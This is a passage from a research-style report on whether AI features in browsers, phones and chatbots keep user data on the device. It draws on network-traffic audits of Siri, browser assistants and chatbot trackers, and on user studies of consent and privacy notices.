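The old assurance could mislead in another way, because Chrome also lets websites use Gemini Nano. Suppose a travel site offers to shorten a customer's complaint about a missed flight, and the complaint mentions an illness. The site's code passes the text to the browser, which runs the model on the customer's own computer and returns the summary. The code can then send both the complaint and the summary to the travel company's server, as it could with anything else typed into the page.

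The travel company still learns about the illness even when the inference is entirely local. If the website belongs to Google, the text can reach Google's servers although the model sent nothing. The website's privacy policy governs what happens to it there.

Google and others have proposed interfaces of this kind as standards for every browser. Under the public design document for the summarising and rewriting tools, each browser can use a local or cloud model, and the interface is designed to hide the choice from the website's developer. Reviewers at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, disagreed over whether the model's location matters.

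Where the model runs seems to matter most when the website is honest. A website that already has the user's text can send it to any server, so a local model offers little protection against a website the user should not have trusted. But a hospital might use the interface to simplify a letter, having tested it in a browser with a local model, and tell patients that their text never leaves their computer. In a browser that uses a cloud model, the same code would send the letter to the browser's maker or to a company the maker had hired. The hospital's statement would then be false, and the hospital might have no way to find out.

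### Windows and Office

Microsoft's documentation describes a similar split between a local model and the service around it. Cocreator, a Paint feature that Microsoft introduced in 2024, generates pictures locally on PCs with a special AI chip. It still needs an internet connection and a Microsoft account, because Microsoft uses an online service to check for harmful content. Microsoft discloses that it collects users' prompts, along with user and device identifiers, to prevent abuse.

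Recall, another feature for these PCs, regularly saves images of the screen so that the user can search them later. Microsoft promises that the PC analyses and stores the images locally, without sending them to Microsoft, and that Recall stays off until the user opts in. A user told only that both features use on-device AI would not know that they differ in this way.

Office programs use the vaguer term "connected experiences" for features that rely on Microsoft's servers. The word "connected" implies that the internet is involved but gives little indication that the user's document will be sent over it. A single privacy setting covers all the features that "analyze your content", including PowerPoint's design suggestions and the Copilot assistant, so a person who uses it to refuse one feature loses them all. In 2025 Microsoft gave home subscribers a separate checkbox for Copilot in individual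 programs, which let them turn it off without losing the other features.

### Prompts, logs and switches

Apple and Samsung have tried several other ways to inform users or let them refuse. EFF proposed two more switches in its review, and Apple has adopted one of them.

| Design | What the user learns | When | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Google Cloud prompt | This feature will send content to Google Cloud | Before sending, unless the user has chosen to allow it always | The generated image or shape |
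| Apple's ChatGPT prompt | This request would go to ChatGPT | Before sending | ChatGPT's answer |
| Apple's request log | Which requests left the device | Afterwards, if logging was already on | It offers no way to refuse |
| Samsung's on-device-only switch | Some Galaxy AI features use the cloud | When the user finds the setting | The cloud features, including summaries |
| Per-app AI permission | The AI can read this app unless the user blocks it | When the user finds the setting | The AI's help with that app, even on the device |

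Apple's Google Cloud prompt is a good point-of-use notice in most respects because it names the recipient and appears while the user can still stop. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* described it in July 2026, when it had appeared in the shape-generation tools of Apple's office apps on iOS 26 and in Freeform, a drawing app, on the iOS 27 beta. Cult of Mac's *Apple just added a Google Cloud warning for your iPhone’s AI features* reports that users can allow it once or always. However, someone who chooses "always" while drawing an arrow also agrees to the processing of any confidential diagram they make later.

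The two outlets disagree about what the prompt means. 9to5Mac links it to Apple's decision to extend PCC from its own servers to machines in Google Cloud. Cult of Mac says the prompt concerns a few features that Apple runs on Google's servers and has nothing to do with PCC or the new Siri.

Apple's description favours Cult of Mac's account. *Pages & Privacy*, dated 17 November 2026, lists Google Cloud beside OpenAI as a "third party" to which users may choose to send content. Apple writes that these companies must use the content only to fulfil the request, must not train on it and must not store it unless the law requires them to. These terms restrict what a recipient may do with data it can read, whereas Apple claims that the operator of PCC cannot read the data at all.

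If this reading is right, Apple asks permission only when another company receives the content, not whenever the content leaves the device. That policy is defensible and spares users many prompts, but it could also mislead them. Someone who has seen the Google Cloud warning may conclude that a request without one never reaches Google's machines, yet PCC can now run on those machines and Apple shows no prompt for it.

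Users of the older Siri can still switch off the ChatGPT prompt, but according to OpenAI, users of Siri AI cannot. This protects them from switching it off once and forgetting that they did. They also lose little by refusing, because the rest of Siri works without ChatGPT.

Apple's log covers the transfers that happen without prompting the user. Apple says the log lists requests processed by PCC, including those that began on an Apple Watch, and requests that supported features send to extensions such as ChatGPT. Recent requests may be missing if the phone's face or fingerprint recognition is temporarily disabled.

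A log is useful to researchers and to users deciding whether to keep a feature, but it comes too late to support consent to the requests it records. Readers must also be able to understand the log. EFF welcomed Google's Gemini activity history as a way to audit what the company collects, but found unexplained entries such as "Prompted a Communications query".

With Samsung's switch, by contrast, users don't need to know where each feature runs. Knodel and colleagues describe it as a way to turn off the cloud features while keeping those on the device. Anyone who wants all AI processing to stay on the phone can set it once, and Samsung's own features should then stay on the device whatever the battery level or message length. But most Galaxy AI features other than translation used the cloud when the researchers looked, so the switch would have disabled them. SlashGear also warned that the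 switch does not control separate AI apps.

EFF's review urged Apple and Google to offer the same kind of mode, but Apple had not done so by June 2026. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, someone asked whether an organisation could allow Apple Intelligence only where it stayed on the device. An Apple product manager replied that it could not. The manager said administrators could turn off individual features that might use PCC or an outside service, which requires them to know which features those are.

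Apple did adopt EFF's other proposal, a permission that lets users keep the system's AI out of a chosen app. When iOS 27 came out, limiting what Siri could read in an app took several switches, and neither users nor app developers could stop it from reading the screen. iOS 27.2, released in October 2026, added a list called Excluded Apps. EFF's campaign sought a stricter rule for encrypted chats, with no access unless the user had opted in. As Klosowski (2026) explains in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, EFF worried that messages might leave the device without the user's knowledge, even with privacy protections built into the cloud systems.

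According to anoni.net, a user who excludes Messages can no longer ask Siri to read or answer a text, and a user who excludes Signal cannot ask about anything on Signal's screen. Because Siri cannot read an excluded app, anoni.net infers that the app's content does not leave the phone with a request. The inference is sensible, but it rests on descriptions of the setting, and nobody has reported testing it. Apple's release notes add only that the list controls which apps Siri, Search and suggestions can access.

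Siri can still read an app by default until the user excludes it. The same update also let Siri AI draw on voicemails, photos attached to messages, the people invited to calendar events, and Safari's browsing history. Excluding an app affects only one phone. If another member of a Signal group has not excluded the app, their Siri can still read the conversation.

Gemini's equivalent has a better default, because users must connect an app before Gemini can use it. But two broader permissions bypass this requirement. Device Assistance lets Gemini read notifications from every app, and it is also necessary for simple tasks such as setting a timer. The other permission lets Gemini read whatever is on the screen. Users cannot set either permission app by app, so both can expose Signal messages even though Signal does not support Gemini's app connections. Requiring access to notifications to set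 a timer resembles the pressure that Solove calls cajoling, since the task does not involve reading messages.

A per-app permission also doesn't let users choose where processing happens. Turning it off blocks summaries written on the phone as well as those written on a server. An iPhone owner who would let the phone summarise a Signal conversation, but would never send the conversation to a server, must either exclude Signal altogether or let Apple's software determine where it is processed.

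## What network measurements show about data leaving devices

An iPhone owner who lets Apple's software choose where to send data can still, in principle, find out where it goes. Anything that leaves a phone or computer crosses a network, and a researcher who controls that network can record it. Such recordings have supported some companies' accounts of their AI features and contradicted others.

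### Recording and decrypting traffic

Researchers can record a device's traffic at a router or with a phone app that handles every connection. Almost all software now encrypts what it sends, which hides the content. The recording still shows when data left, how much, and usually the server's name, because the device generally has to look up that name and send it before encryption starts.

The size of an upload can sometimes show that a document was not sent. Suppose a letter from a clinic has 600 words, or roughly 3,600 characters. Ordinary text of that length takes up more than a thousand bytes even after compression, so if pressing "Summarise" sets off an upload of only 200 bytes, the upload can't contain the full letter, though it could easily contain a label such as "health, urgent". An upload of 5,000 bytes might be the letter or a crash report.

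Server names can show which of a company's systems received a request. Magid (2025), in *AppleStorm*, used Apple's guide for company networks to list separate addresses for Siri's dictation servers, its search service, PCC and the link to ChatGPT. But a server name can also make analytics data look like ordinary chatbot traffic. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, studied the websites of 20 chatbots and found that Microsoft's Copilot sent data for Clarity, a tool that records how people use a page, to Copilot's own address. Some requests to ChatGPT's address contained fields associated with two outside analytics companies.

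To read the content, researchers use an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between the device and the internet. They install their own certificate on the device so that it accepts the proxy in place of the real server. The proxy then relays traffic between the device and the server and records it. Some apps resist this through certificate pinning, which makes them accept only a particular certificate and refuse the proxy's. Pinning protects users from eavesdroppers, but it also keeps out anyone who wants to check the company's claims. Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What's On Your Mind?*, tried to get round such protections in 20 Android apps for mental health and coaching. They could read the traffic of eight, but for the other twelve they had little more than the names of the servers.

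### What Siri sent from a Mac

Magid, a researcher at the security company Lumia, examined Siri on a Mac running macOS Sequoia with Apple Intelligence switched on. An intercepting proxy captured the traffic, and a second tool altered the running Siri process so it stopped checking for the pinned certificate.

The requests "Hello", "What can you do?" and "What is the time right now?" produced no network traffic, so Siri probably answered them locally. "What is the weather today?" sent one packet to the dictation server and another to the search service. Siri did not use certificate pinning on the search connection, so Magid read that packet first and worked out what its fields meant without Apple's description of the format.

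The packet Siri sent for a weather question listed the weather apps on the Mac, including one inside a virtual machine, a simulated Windows PC that Magid ran on the computer. A question about email produced a list of the installed email programs. The weather packet also contained the coordinates of the café where Magid was working. A forecast needs a location, but according to Magid, Siri attaches it to every request once the user has allowed location sharing. Siri's privacy policy mentions this, and users can turn it off. The packet also included details of audio on the Mac, among them the title of a confidential document from Notion, a note-taking app, which has no obvious bearing on the weather.

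With the pinning disabled, Magid could also read the data sent to the dictation server, which included a list of the apps open at the time. When Magid had Siri send a WhatsApp message, Siri sent Apple the text, the recipient's phone number and other identifiers. Switching off the setting that lets Siri "learn" from WhatsApp made no difference.

Magid then blocked Siri's connection to Apple's servers, and the WhatsApp message still went through, so Siri didn't need the servers to work out the app, the recipient or the wording. The company had said in *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025) that Siri reads out unread messages without sending their contents to Apple's servers "because that isn't necessary to fulfill the request". The same reasoning would keep a dictated message on the device. Apple's servers might still help with harder requests, such as one in which Siri has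 misheard a name, but the traffic doesn't show why Apple's engineers had Siri send easy ones too.

The slides for Magid's talk at the Black Hat security conference classify messages, email and calendar requests as on-device. Yet for all three, Siri sent the dictation server information about which apps were open and what audio was playing. Apple could still truthfully have described these requests as processed on the Mac. Siri sent questions for ChatGPT through its link to ChatGPT and also sent a copy to its own servers.

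### Apple's changing answer

Lumia reported the findings to Apple in February 2025. According to Magid, Apple acknowledged the issue in March and said it would work towards a fix. In July, Apple told Magid that this was not a privacy issue with Apple Intelligence. It attributed the issue to how other companies' services, such as WhatsApp, used SiriKit, the set of tools through which apps connect to Siri.

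Magid replied that messages sent through Siri with iMessage, Apple's own service, behaved the same way. Magid also built a small messaging app from Apple's SiriKit documentation, and Siri sent its messages to Apple too. SiriKit may still be the route by which the text travels, but misuse by WhatsApp is a poor explanation, because an app that follows Apple's instructions gets the same result.

Apple told CyberScoop that it "respectfully disagrees" with the research, and pointed to SiriKit and its Siri policies (*Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence's data handling*, 2025). Apple's objection has merit on disclosure, since those policies do cover dictated messages.

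CyberScoop's article contradicts itself about where the WhatsApp messages went. It first places the data flows outside PCC, then says the messages went through PCC. Magid reports that they went to Siri's servers and that Apple confirmed these were not part of PCC, so the protections Apple advertises for PCC did not cover them. The article also says the transfer to Apple continued while Apple's servers were blocked, which would be impossible. It was the delivery of the message to WhatsApp that continued.

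Lumia sells a product that monitors AI traffic inside organisations, and Magid's article ends by promoting it, so the company has a reason to make the findings sound alarming. Phrases such as "shattering your privacy expectations" overstate the evidence. The captures are more credible, because Magid names the tools and servers, which would let another skilled researcher repeat the work, and because Apple disputed what the transfer meant but did not deny that it took place.

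AppleStorm is good evidence about Siri on a Mac in early 2025 but weak evidence about an iPhone today. The WhatsApp test is worth repeating on iOS 27, because Siri AI may now send a dictated message to PCC instead, but nobody appears to have published a repeat. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* noted in June 2026 that Apple had not yet opened its new cloud arrangement to the outside inspection it invites for PCC.

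### Browser assistants that read the page

Browser extensions are easier to study than Siri, and there are larger audits of them. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) studied ten popular AI assistants for Chrome, the largest with 4 million installations. They tested each one on 20 websites, ten public and ten private, by asking it to summarise a page and then answer a question about it. They used their own accounts to open the private pages, which included a university health portal, an email inbox and a tax refund form.

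Unlike Chrome, which runs Gemini Nano on the user's computer, none of the ten assistants ran a model locally. Nine sent requests to their own servers, which then called a model. The audit classes the tenth, ChatGPT for Google, as "client-side", meaning that the browser contacted ChatGPT directly, not that the model ran locally.

Several assistants sent whole pages to their makers. Harpa collected health records, academic records and private messages, although its page in Chrome's extension store read "we do not collect or sell userdata". Contradicting a published assurance is a more serious failure than having an obscure policy. Merlin also collected what users had typed into forms, including a social security number on the tax page, and sent users' questions to Google Analytics, a service that measures how people use websites.

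Some of this data transfer is necessary, because an assistant with a remote model has to send a page off the device to summarise it. The audit found that none of the ten assistants monitored general browsing, such as scrolling and clicks, in the background. The researchers had generally activated the assistants themselves, but two produced answers automatically whenever the user ran a web search. Some of the data was also unnecessary for the task, since an assistant can summarise a tax page without the number in the form.

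Other designs exposed less data. For summaries, Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and its server then fetched the page. The server had no access to the user's logins, so it could not retrieve private pages. Wiseone asked for permission on each new website, which gave people a chance to refuse before opening their medical records.

### Chatbots and their trackers

People who type into a chatbot's website have good reason to expect the company behind it to receive their words, but less reason to expect an advertising company to receive them too. In the study by Jazlan and colleagues, 17 of the 20 chatbots shared some information with at least one outside company during a single conversation. Three sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft's Clarity. The test prompt was "pregnancy test near me", and Clarity received both the question and pieces of the answer.

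Gemini was among the three chatbots that contacted no outside company, but it sent the page title, which included words from the prompt, to Google Analytics. Google owns both services, so the study did not count this as sharing with a third party. A large company can look better on this measure than a small one simply because it owns its analytics service. Private chat modes substantially reduced tracking in the chatbots that offered them.

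In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on 42 chatbots in May 2026. They submitted a prompt, opened a second chat and switched between the two. Twenty-one services sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. One health chatbot passed on a message that began "I've been feeling really anxious".

The extra steps mattered because many chatbots title a conversation only after the first prompt. Jazlan and colleagues stopped after one answer and found that page titles carried words from the prompt to outside companies on 4 of 20 chatbots. Bekos and colleagues found that titles reached trackers on 13 of their 25 general-purpose chatbots. The samples and dates differ, so test length may not explain the whole gap, but a short test will miss some transfers.

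Bekos and colleagues also found how the titles reached trackers, which they could not have learned from traffic alone. They used a version of the Chromium browser that logs each operation a web page's code performs. Trackers have long read the titles of web pages, which on a news site reveals the headline. A chatbot puts a summary of the conversation in the page title, so trackers read that too. The researchers regard this as inadvertent, but it can still identify people. On 8 of those 13 general-purpose chatbots, a single company received both the conversation's title or text and the user's email address.

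The testers accepted every cookie prompt, so a chatbot company could argue that these users had agreed. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens on nine services when people refuse. Some trackers started only after the user accepted optional cookies, but most ran regardless of the choice. According to Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active, which gives people who refuse a false idea of what they have prevented.

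Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps disclosed material from conversations, which could be a title, a prompt, a screenshot or just a link. A link to a chat behind a login identifies the chat without opening it, whereas a public link lets whoever receives it read everything. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner criticised an earlier report from the same research institute for blurring this difference. On ndurner's reading, the only links in that report that could have opened a conversation came from Grok and some configurations of Perplexity. The institute had conceded that "we do not yet have evidence that conversations are read by trackers". The criticism is fair for links, but it doesn't apply to the cases in which text from a conversation reached a tracker.

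### Apps that call another company's AI

A phone app with an AI feature often has no model of its own. *LLMs in Mobile Apps* (2025) identified 132 apps that used other companies' models through an API, and 87 of them sent requests directly to the API over the web. A recording of the phone's network traffic shows the AI company when requests go there directly, but shows only the app maker's server when they go through that server first.

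Georgiou and colleagues encountered both situations in the mental health apps they tested in summer 2026. They typed a marker phrase, "PURPLE-CANARY-1234", into the chats and searched the traffic for it. In the five chat apps they could use and whose traffic they could decrypt, the phrase went to the app maker's own servers. They could not tell from the phone whether those servers passed it to an AI company.

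One exception was Rocky, a coaching app that sent the text of every coaching message from the phone to Amazon Polly, a text-to-speech service. Rocky's privacy policy mentioned neither Amazon nor speech synthesis. Although the app wrote these messages, a coach's reply to someone's troubles usually reveals what the troubles are.

Rosebud, a journaling app, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq in its policy. The researchers saw it download a list of models that also included Gemma, which Google makes. The list doesn't establish that Google was an undisclosed recipient of anyone's journal, because other companies can run Gemma on their own servers.

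For most of the apps, users would have to rely on the privacy policy. Georgiou and colleagues read 25 policies, though they could not fully test five of the apps because these required access codes. Fourteen policies stated that outside AI companies process user data, but only five named any. The policies of three apps built around an AI chatbot did not mention outside AI. These apps may run their own models, or their policies may omit the information. The researchers caution that such gaps can come from copied policy text or ready-made software components and do not prove deliberate misconduct.

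### Past the first server

Researchers have tried to work out from the outside what happens to data after it reaches a company's servers. Smart speakers were an early case because their owners can't inspect the software. *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2022) recorded the traffic of Amazon's speakers at the router and compared invented users who talked to various Alexa apps with a control user who did not. It found that 41 advertisers matched their cookies with Amazon's, which lets two companies recognise the same person. Those advertisers also matched cookies with 247 other third parties. The traffic going into the speaker's server would not have revealed these recipients.

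Vekaria and colleagues tested whether browser assistants remember details about their users. They posed as a rich millennial man from southern California who liked horses, revealed these details in searches, and then asked the assistants yes-or-no questions about them. ChatGPT for Google answered no to all five questions in a control run and yes to all five after the searches, and it also used the profile in a new tab. Sider also answered yes to all five after the searches, but it had already answered yes about age and interests in the control run, so only three of its answers are evidence of memory.

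Even a correct answer doesn't prove that a server kept the data. Two of the assistants, Harpa and one called Copilot: AI Assistant, stored the whole chat history in the browser and resent it with every question. Such an assistant could seem to remember a user even if its server had deleted everything.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) ran a similar test on PCC. It built a way to send custom requests to Apple's servers and found that the responses did not depend on earlier state. This supports Apple's promise that PCC keeps nothing between requests but does not prove it, because the responses would look the same if a server kept a copy of a request and never used it in an answer.

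### Counting hidden cloud features

None of these audits can establish what share of all AI features send data without telling the user. They sample popular or particularly sensitive products, and each test covers one version on a few devices. Results also become outdated quickly. The trackers in question had been removed from the ChatGPT and Grok websites before Bekos and colleagues could run the second part of their experiment.

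Scanning app stores automatically would give a broader sample, but it works much better for local AI than for cloud AI. In *Towards Real Smart Apps*, Siu, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched 62,822 Android apps for AI model files and found 335 apps that contained a model. They did not attempt the same for cloud AI. Developers can give a network request any name they like, so an app's code may not show that the server receiving the request runs a model.

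## What user studies show about people's understanding

If a researcher reading an app's code can't always tell whether a feature uses a cloud model, the person using it has little chance of knowing. Network recordings can show where her data went, but whether she knowingly agreed depends on what she believed, which researchers can learn only by asking and watching people. They have three separate questions to answer, and the answers don't all support the same conclusion: whether people know where their data goes, whether they mind once told, and whether a notice changes what they do.

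### The least popular control

The most direct evidence on local processing comes from a Duke University study, *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers audited 87 chatbot apps from Apple's App Store to see which privacy and security controls the apps offered. They started with the most popular apps and stopped when two random batches in a row revealed no new controls. They found nine controls, including "local-only processing", which lets the user choose whether the AI runs on the device or in the cloud.

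They then surveyed 354 adults in the United States who used a chatbot for emotional support at least monthly. Each participant read about four of the nine controls. For each one, they imagined a chatbot that offered it and rated how the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel and how helpful they expected it to be. The table shows odds ratios relative to the option to delete a conversation. A ratio below 1 means the control got lower ratings than deletion.

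| Control | Willingness to use | Feeling of protection | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete account and data | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| Anonymous chat | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| No login required | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Sharing controls | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Extra login step | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Opt-out from model training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
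| Local-only processing | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Of the features compared, participants were least likely to say that local-only processing would make them more willing to use the chatbot. The odds ratio relative to a delete button was 0.25, so a participant with a 50% chance of saying this about a delete button (odds of 1 to 1) would have a 20% chance of saying it about local-only processing (odds of 1 to 4).

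The option didn't necessarily put people off. The ratios compare each control with deletion, which was very popular, so a control could score far below deletion and still make people more willing than having no control would. The chatbots were also hypothetical, and participants didn't have to give anything up for the privacy they said they wanted.

Thirty-three participants voiced confusion about local-only processing, one of the controls they were asked to rate. Each person was shown four of the nine controls, so about 157 people should have seen this one, and roughly one in five of them voiced confusion. One took it to mean "the option to pick up the convo on another device", and another thought it made the chatbot faster. Only 4% of those shown the control said they had used it in emotional conversations, though few apps offered it.

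The real level of confusion is probably higher than the study found. After each scenario, participants had to pick the correct definition of the control from a list, and Kwesi and colleagues excluded anyone who got two or more wrong. This is a reasonable way to remove careless answers, but it also removes some of the people who understood least.

Even someone who fully understood local processing might prefer the option to delete their conversations. Many participants were less worried about the company than about the people around them, such as a "snoopy spouse" or relatives who knew the phone's password. Processing a conversation on the phone hides it from the company but not from other people who can open the phone. Deleting it at least keeps those people from finding it.

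Kwesi and colleagues suggest replacing "local-only processing" with "Your conversations never leave your device", but they did not test this wording. It is much easier to understand. However, it is a stronger claim than saying that inference runs locally, and it would be false for Chrome's scam detector.

### Who people think is listening

A user may also be mistaken about who receives the data. For *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns*, Cuadra, Sabie and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people aged 62 to 85 who lived alone in New York. Each had spent at least five weeks with an Amazon Echo Show, a speaker with a screen and Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. The researchers gave them cards describing flows of information, such as "the questions you've asked Alexa" going to an Amazon employee, and asked them to sort the flows into appropriate and inappropriate.

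The participants generally treated the device itself as the recipient of what they said. They knew Amazon mainly as a shop or a delivery firm. One participant, who wished the speaker good morning and good night and trusted it more than many people, said, "The only Amazon I know are the ones that deliver packages to people's homes." Three of the five thought it inappropriate for Amazon's staff to receive records of when they had used Alexa, which Amazon routinely logs.

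The interviews show that people can hold these beliefs after weeks of daily use. However, the interviews took place during the pandemic, and five people are too few to show how common the beliefs are among older adults or anyone else. By Faden and Beauchamp's standard, a person who thinks she is talking only to the speaker has not authorised Amazon to receive the recording.

Younger and more experienced users can keep in mind both the assistant they are talking to and the company behind it. In interviews about disclosing a disability to chatbots, *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) found that people judged the same disclosure by different norms depending on whether they were thinking of the assistant or the company. Knowing that the company exists may therefore not be enough for informed consent if the chat's design keeps users' attention on the assistant.

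Knowing less about a service can also make people trust it more. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) examined how people pictured the flow of data through chatbots and their plugins, which are add-ons for tasks such as booking a hotel. Participants had elaborate ideas about the chatbot company's own plugins and simple ideas about other companies' plugins, but they trusted the other companies' plugins more. The study links this higher trust to the simpler ideas. If that is right, people who say in a survey that they are comfortable with an outside AI company may feel that way because they haven't thought much about it.

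### Whether people mind

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026*. Of these, 71% thought the increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought it would make it more secure. In a survey by the market researcher Circana, reported by PC Gamer, a third of consumers did not want AI on their devices. Of that third, 59% cited privacy, which is about one in five of all consumers surveyed, but more said they didn't need AI.

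Neither survey distinguished local from cloud processing, so the results can't show whether people who dislike AI on their phones would mind it less if their data stayed on the device. "AI on your device" might even sound more intrusive to some people than cloud processing.

People express preferences about where their data is stored when given a choice. In a Swiss experiment on donating chatbot conversations to a public-interest AI project, *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) gave 102 participants a dashboard for setting the terms. Of these, 68.6% chose storage in Switzerland or the EU, though 73.5% were willing to donate whole conversations. However, participants were choosing only among servers, for data they were considering donating, and they gave up nothing by choosing Switzerland.

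Half of these participants also saw a "data nutrition label", a short standard summary modelled on food labels. It made no significant difference to any of their settings, but it may have changed their reasons. When asked what had mattered most, 37.0% of those with only the dashboard mentioned control, compared with 10.0% of those who also had the label, who talked more about research and the purpose of the data. The groups were small, but if the label shifts attention from control to good causes without changing people's choices, it is not clear that it helps them to consent.

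People's behaviour looks much less cautious than their stated views. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that the share of participants revealing personal data to ChatGPT rose over time to more than 90%. In a study of health consultations with chatbots, summarised in *PrivacySIM* (2026), people disclosed personal information despite strong privacy concerns, partly for convenience and partly because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that the chatbot would keep it confidential. Participants found disclosure much less acceptable if the data would be stored or passed on. When people share information because they wrongly believe it will stay confidential, this does not show that they would share it without that belief.

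Others share data because they have given up on managing permissions. For *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026), Meng, Liu and colleagues interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014 and went back to them three times, with 25 still taking part in 2023. At first, participants thought apps needed the permissions they requested to work. Later, targeted advertisements made them suspicious, and some began to separate their accounts or give apps misleading signals. By the end, many thought AI could infer so much from ordinary data traces that managing permissions seemed pointless.

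The participants also came to see a permission they had granted years earlier for a single task as an entry point for profiling, a problem that blanket consent shares. The interviewees came through personal contacts in China, where some apps are unusually dominant, so the sequence may not be general. Resignation also appears outside China. In the Duke survey, 59 of the 354 Americans (16.7%) doubted that any control could protect them. One wrote, "I can delete my Facebook account, but I can't make them delete their copy".

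People will press "Summarise" whether they are resigned to cloud processing or don't care about it. Usage figures count both groups the same way, so a company can't infer from a cloud feature's popularity that its users approve of where their data goes.

### Explaining a protected server

Confidential inference is harder for companies to explain because the data does leave the device. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira et al., 2026) tested explanations of the trusted execution environment, the hardware "lockbox" that many such systems rely on. Its two surveys, run in early 2024, had 966 US participants. They imagined a medical study or a smart-home device that would store their data in the cloud with this protection. The first survey compared 12 short explanations, and the second added a list of frequently asked questions.

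People understood the protections better than their limits. In the first survey, they correctly answered 86.5% of true-or-false questions about what the technology does, but only 71.5% of those about what it can't do. Guessing would give 50%. The most useful explanations avoided technical terms and named a specific threat. For example, mentioning malicious software elsewhere on the computer multiplied the odds of a correct answer about that threat by 2.7 to 3.7 in three of the four scenarios. These questions partly tested reading, since the explanation contained the answer.

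Better understanding hardly affected whether people wanted the product. Across the scenarios in the first survey, 20% to 22.4% of respondents were definitely willing to use it, and about half said maybe. The choice of explanation made no significant difference.

Explanations did affect how people felt about the protection itself. In the second survey, 80.3% of those who had received some information said the protection made their data feel definitely or somewhat safe, compared with 52.3% of those who had received none. The lower figure is more troubling because only about 7% of participants had heard of trusted execution environments before, so roughly half of the uninformed group were reassured by an impressive name. Others distrusted the name; one participant was suspicious "especially with the words 'trusted environment'".

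Reading the frequently asked questions helped people answer some questions about features but made them worse at answering two about limits, each in one medical scenario. Because these are two results among many comparisons, they are only suggestive. If the effect is real, a company that publishes more about its secure servers could give customers a more exaggerated idea of what the servers do.

Participants' questions suggest why willingness barely moved. Many wanted to know what would happen to their data later and who on the research team could use it. One asked, "What kind of process ensures that the researchers will not share my data?" These participants understood well enough that a lockbox to keep out snoopers did not address their concerns, and more explanation would not have helped.

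### A notice before sending

Point-of-use notices seem to have more effect on behaviour. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, asked ten computing students to summarise emails, search contracts and do similar tasks with an imitation of ChatGPT. The documents contained names, addresses and social security numbers. The researchers did not tell the students that the study was about privacy.

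In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none used the privacy settings. Of the other two, one removed a few details but later stopped bothering, and the other hardly used the chatbot. In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of personal information. It listed what it had found and offered to remove, disguise or generalise it, but students could ignore the panel. Eight of the ten anonymised something in this session, and five used one of the chatbot's own privacy settings.

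This is a large change, though in a tiny group of technically trained people handling invented data. The panel always came in the second session, so practice could explain some of the effect. It also both identified the problem and offered a one-click remedy. One student said that he wouldn't normally anonymise anything, but that here it was easy. A message saying only that "this text will be sent to our servers" offers no remedy and might have much less effect.

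One student then opted out of model training, turned off the chatbot's memory, and stopped anonymising. He reasoned that the company was "gonna lose a lot of money if they actually train on it". He may be right about training, but the opt-out did not stop the social security numbers from going to the server. He mistook a limit on how the company uses data for a limit on what data it receives. The panel made this mistake easy by presenting both as privacy protections.

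The students also relied heavily on the panel. Four noticed or suspected that their documents contained sensitive details the panel had not flagged, such as a bank account number, but left them in. *A Scoping Review and Guidelines on Privacy Policy's Visualization* (2026) warns that when any automated warning system misses something, people may assume there is no problem. Apple's Google Cloud prompt carries the same risk.

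*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) was a larger trial with less encouraging results. Forty-five frequent chatbot users ran a browser extension for two weeks. It placed a small marker under a chatbot's reply when it detected a problem, which could be private information but was often something else, such as flattery or a made-up fact. Nearly all the users reported greater awareness of AI's risks but showed no clear change in behaviour. The marker appeared after the user had sent the message, whereas the students' panel appeared before, and this difference in timing may matter more than the difference in sample size.

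The extension is also an example of the problem that notices are meant to solve. To check a conversation, it sends the latest exchange and some earlier ones to an outside language model, by default from a different company than the chatbot's. Someone who installs it to be more careful therefore shares her conversations with another recipient. The students' panel detected personal information inside the browser, which shows that a warning tool doesn't have to send conversations elsewhere, at least for simple items such as phone numbers.

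### Too many warnings

None of this shows how people respond after months of use. People stop noticing messages they see all the time (habituation). *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), in its review of earlier research, reports that most quantitative studies have found people dismissing security and privacy notifications more often than researchers would like. The explanation given is habituation in some of these studies and misunderstanding of the warning in others. The two causes call for opposite remedies, since a longer explanation might correct a misunderstanding but give habituated users more text to skip.

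One solution is to interrupt people only when it matters. In *Raising Awareness of Location Information Vulnerabilities in Social Media Photos using LLMs* (2025), a participant said that after too many warnings "they can become numbing", but that they would still pay attention to one about their home address. This is one person's prediction about their own behavior, but it fits Solove's proposal to match the consent request to the risk. It also suggests that if people saw a prompt before every cloud summary, they would soon ignore it, even when the document was the medical letter.

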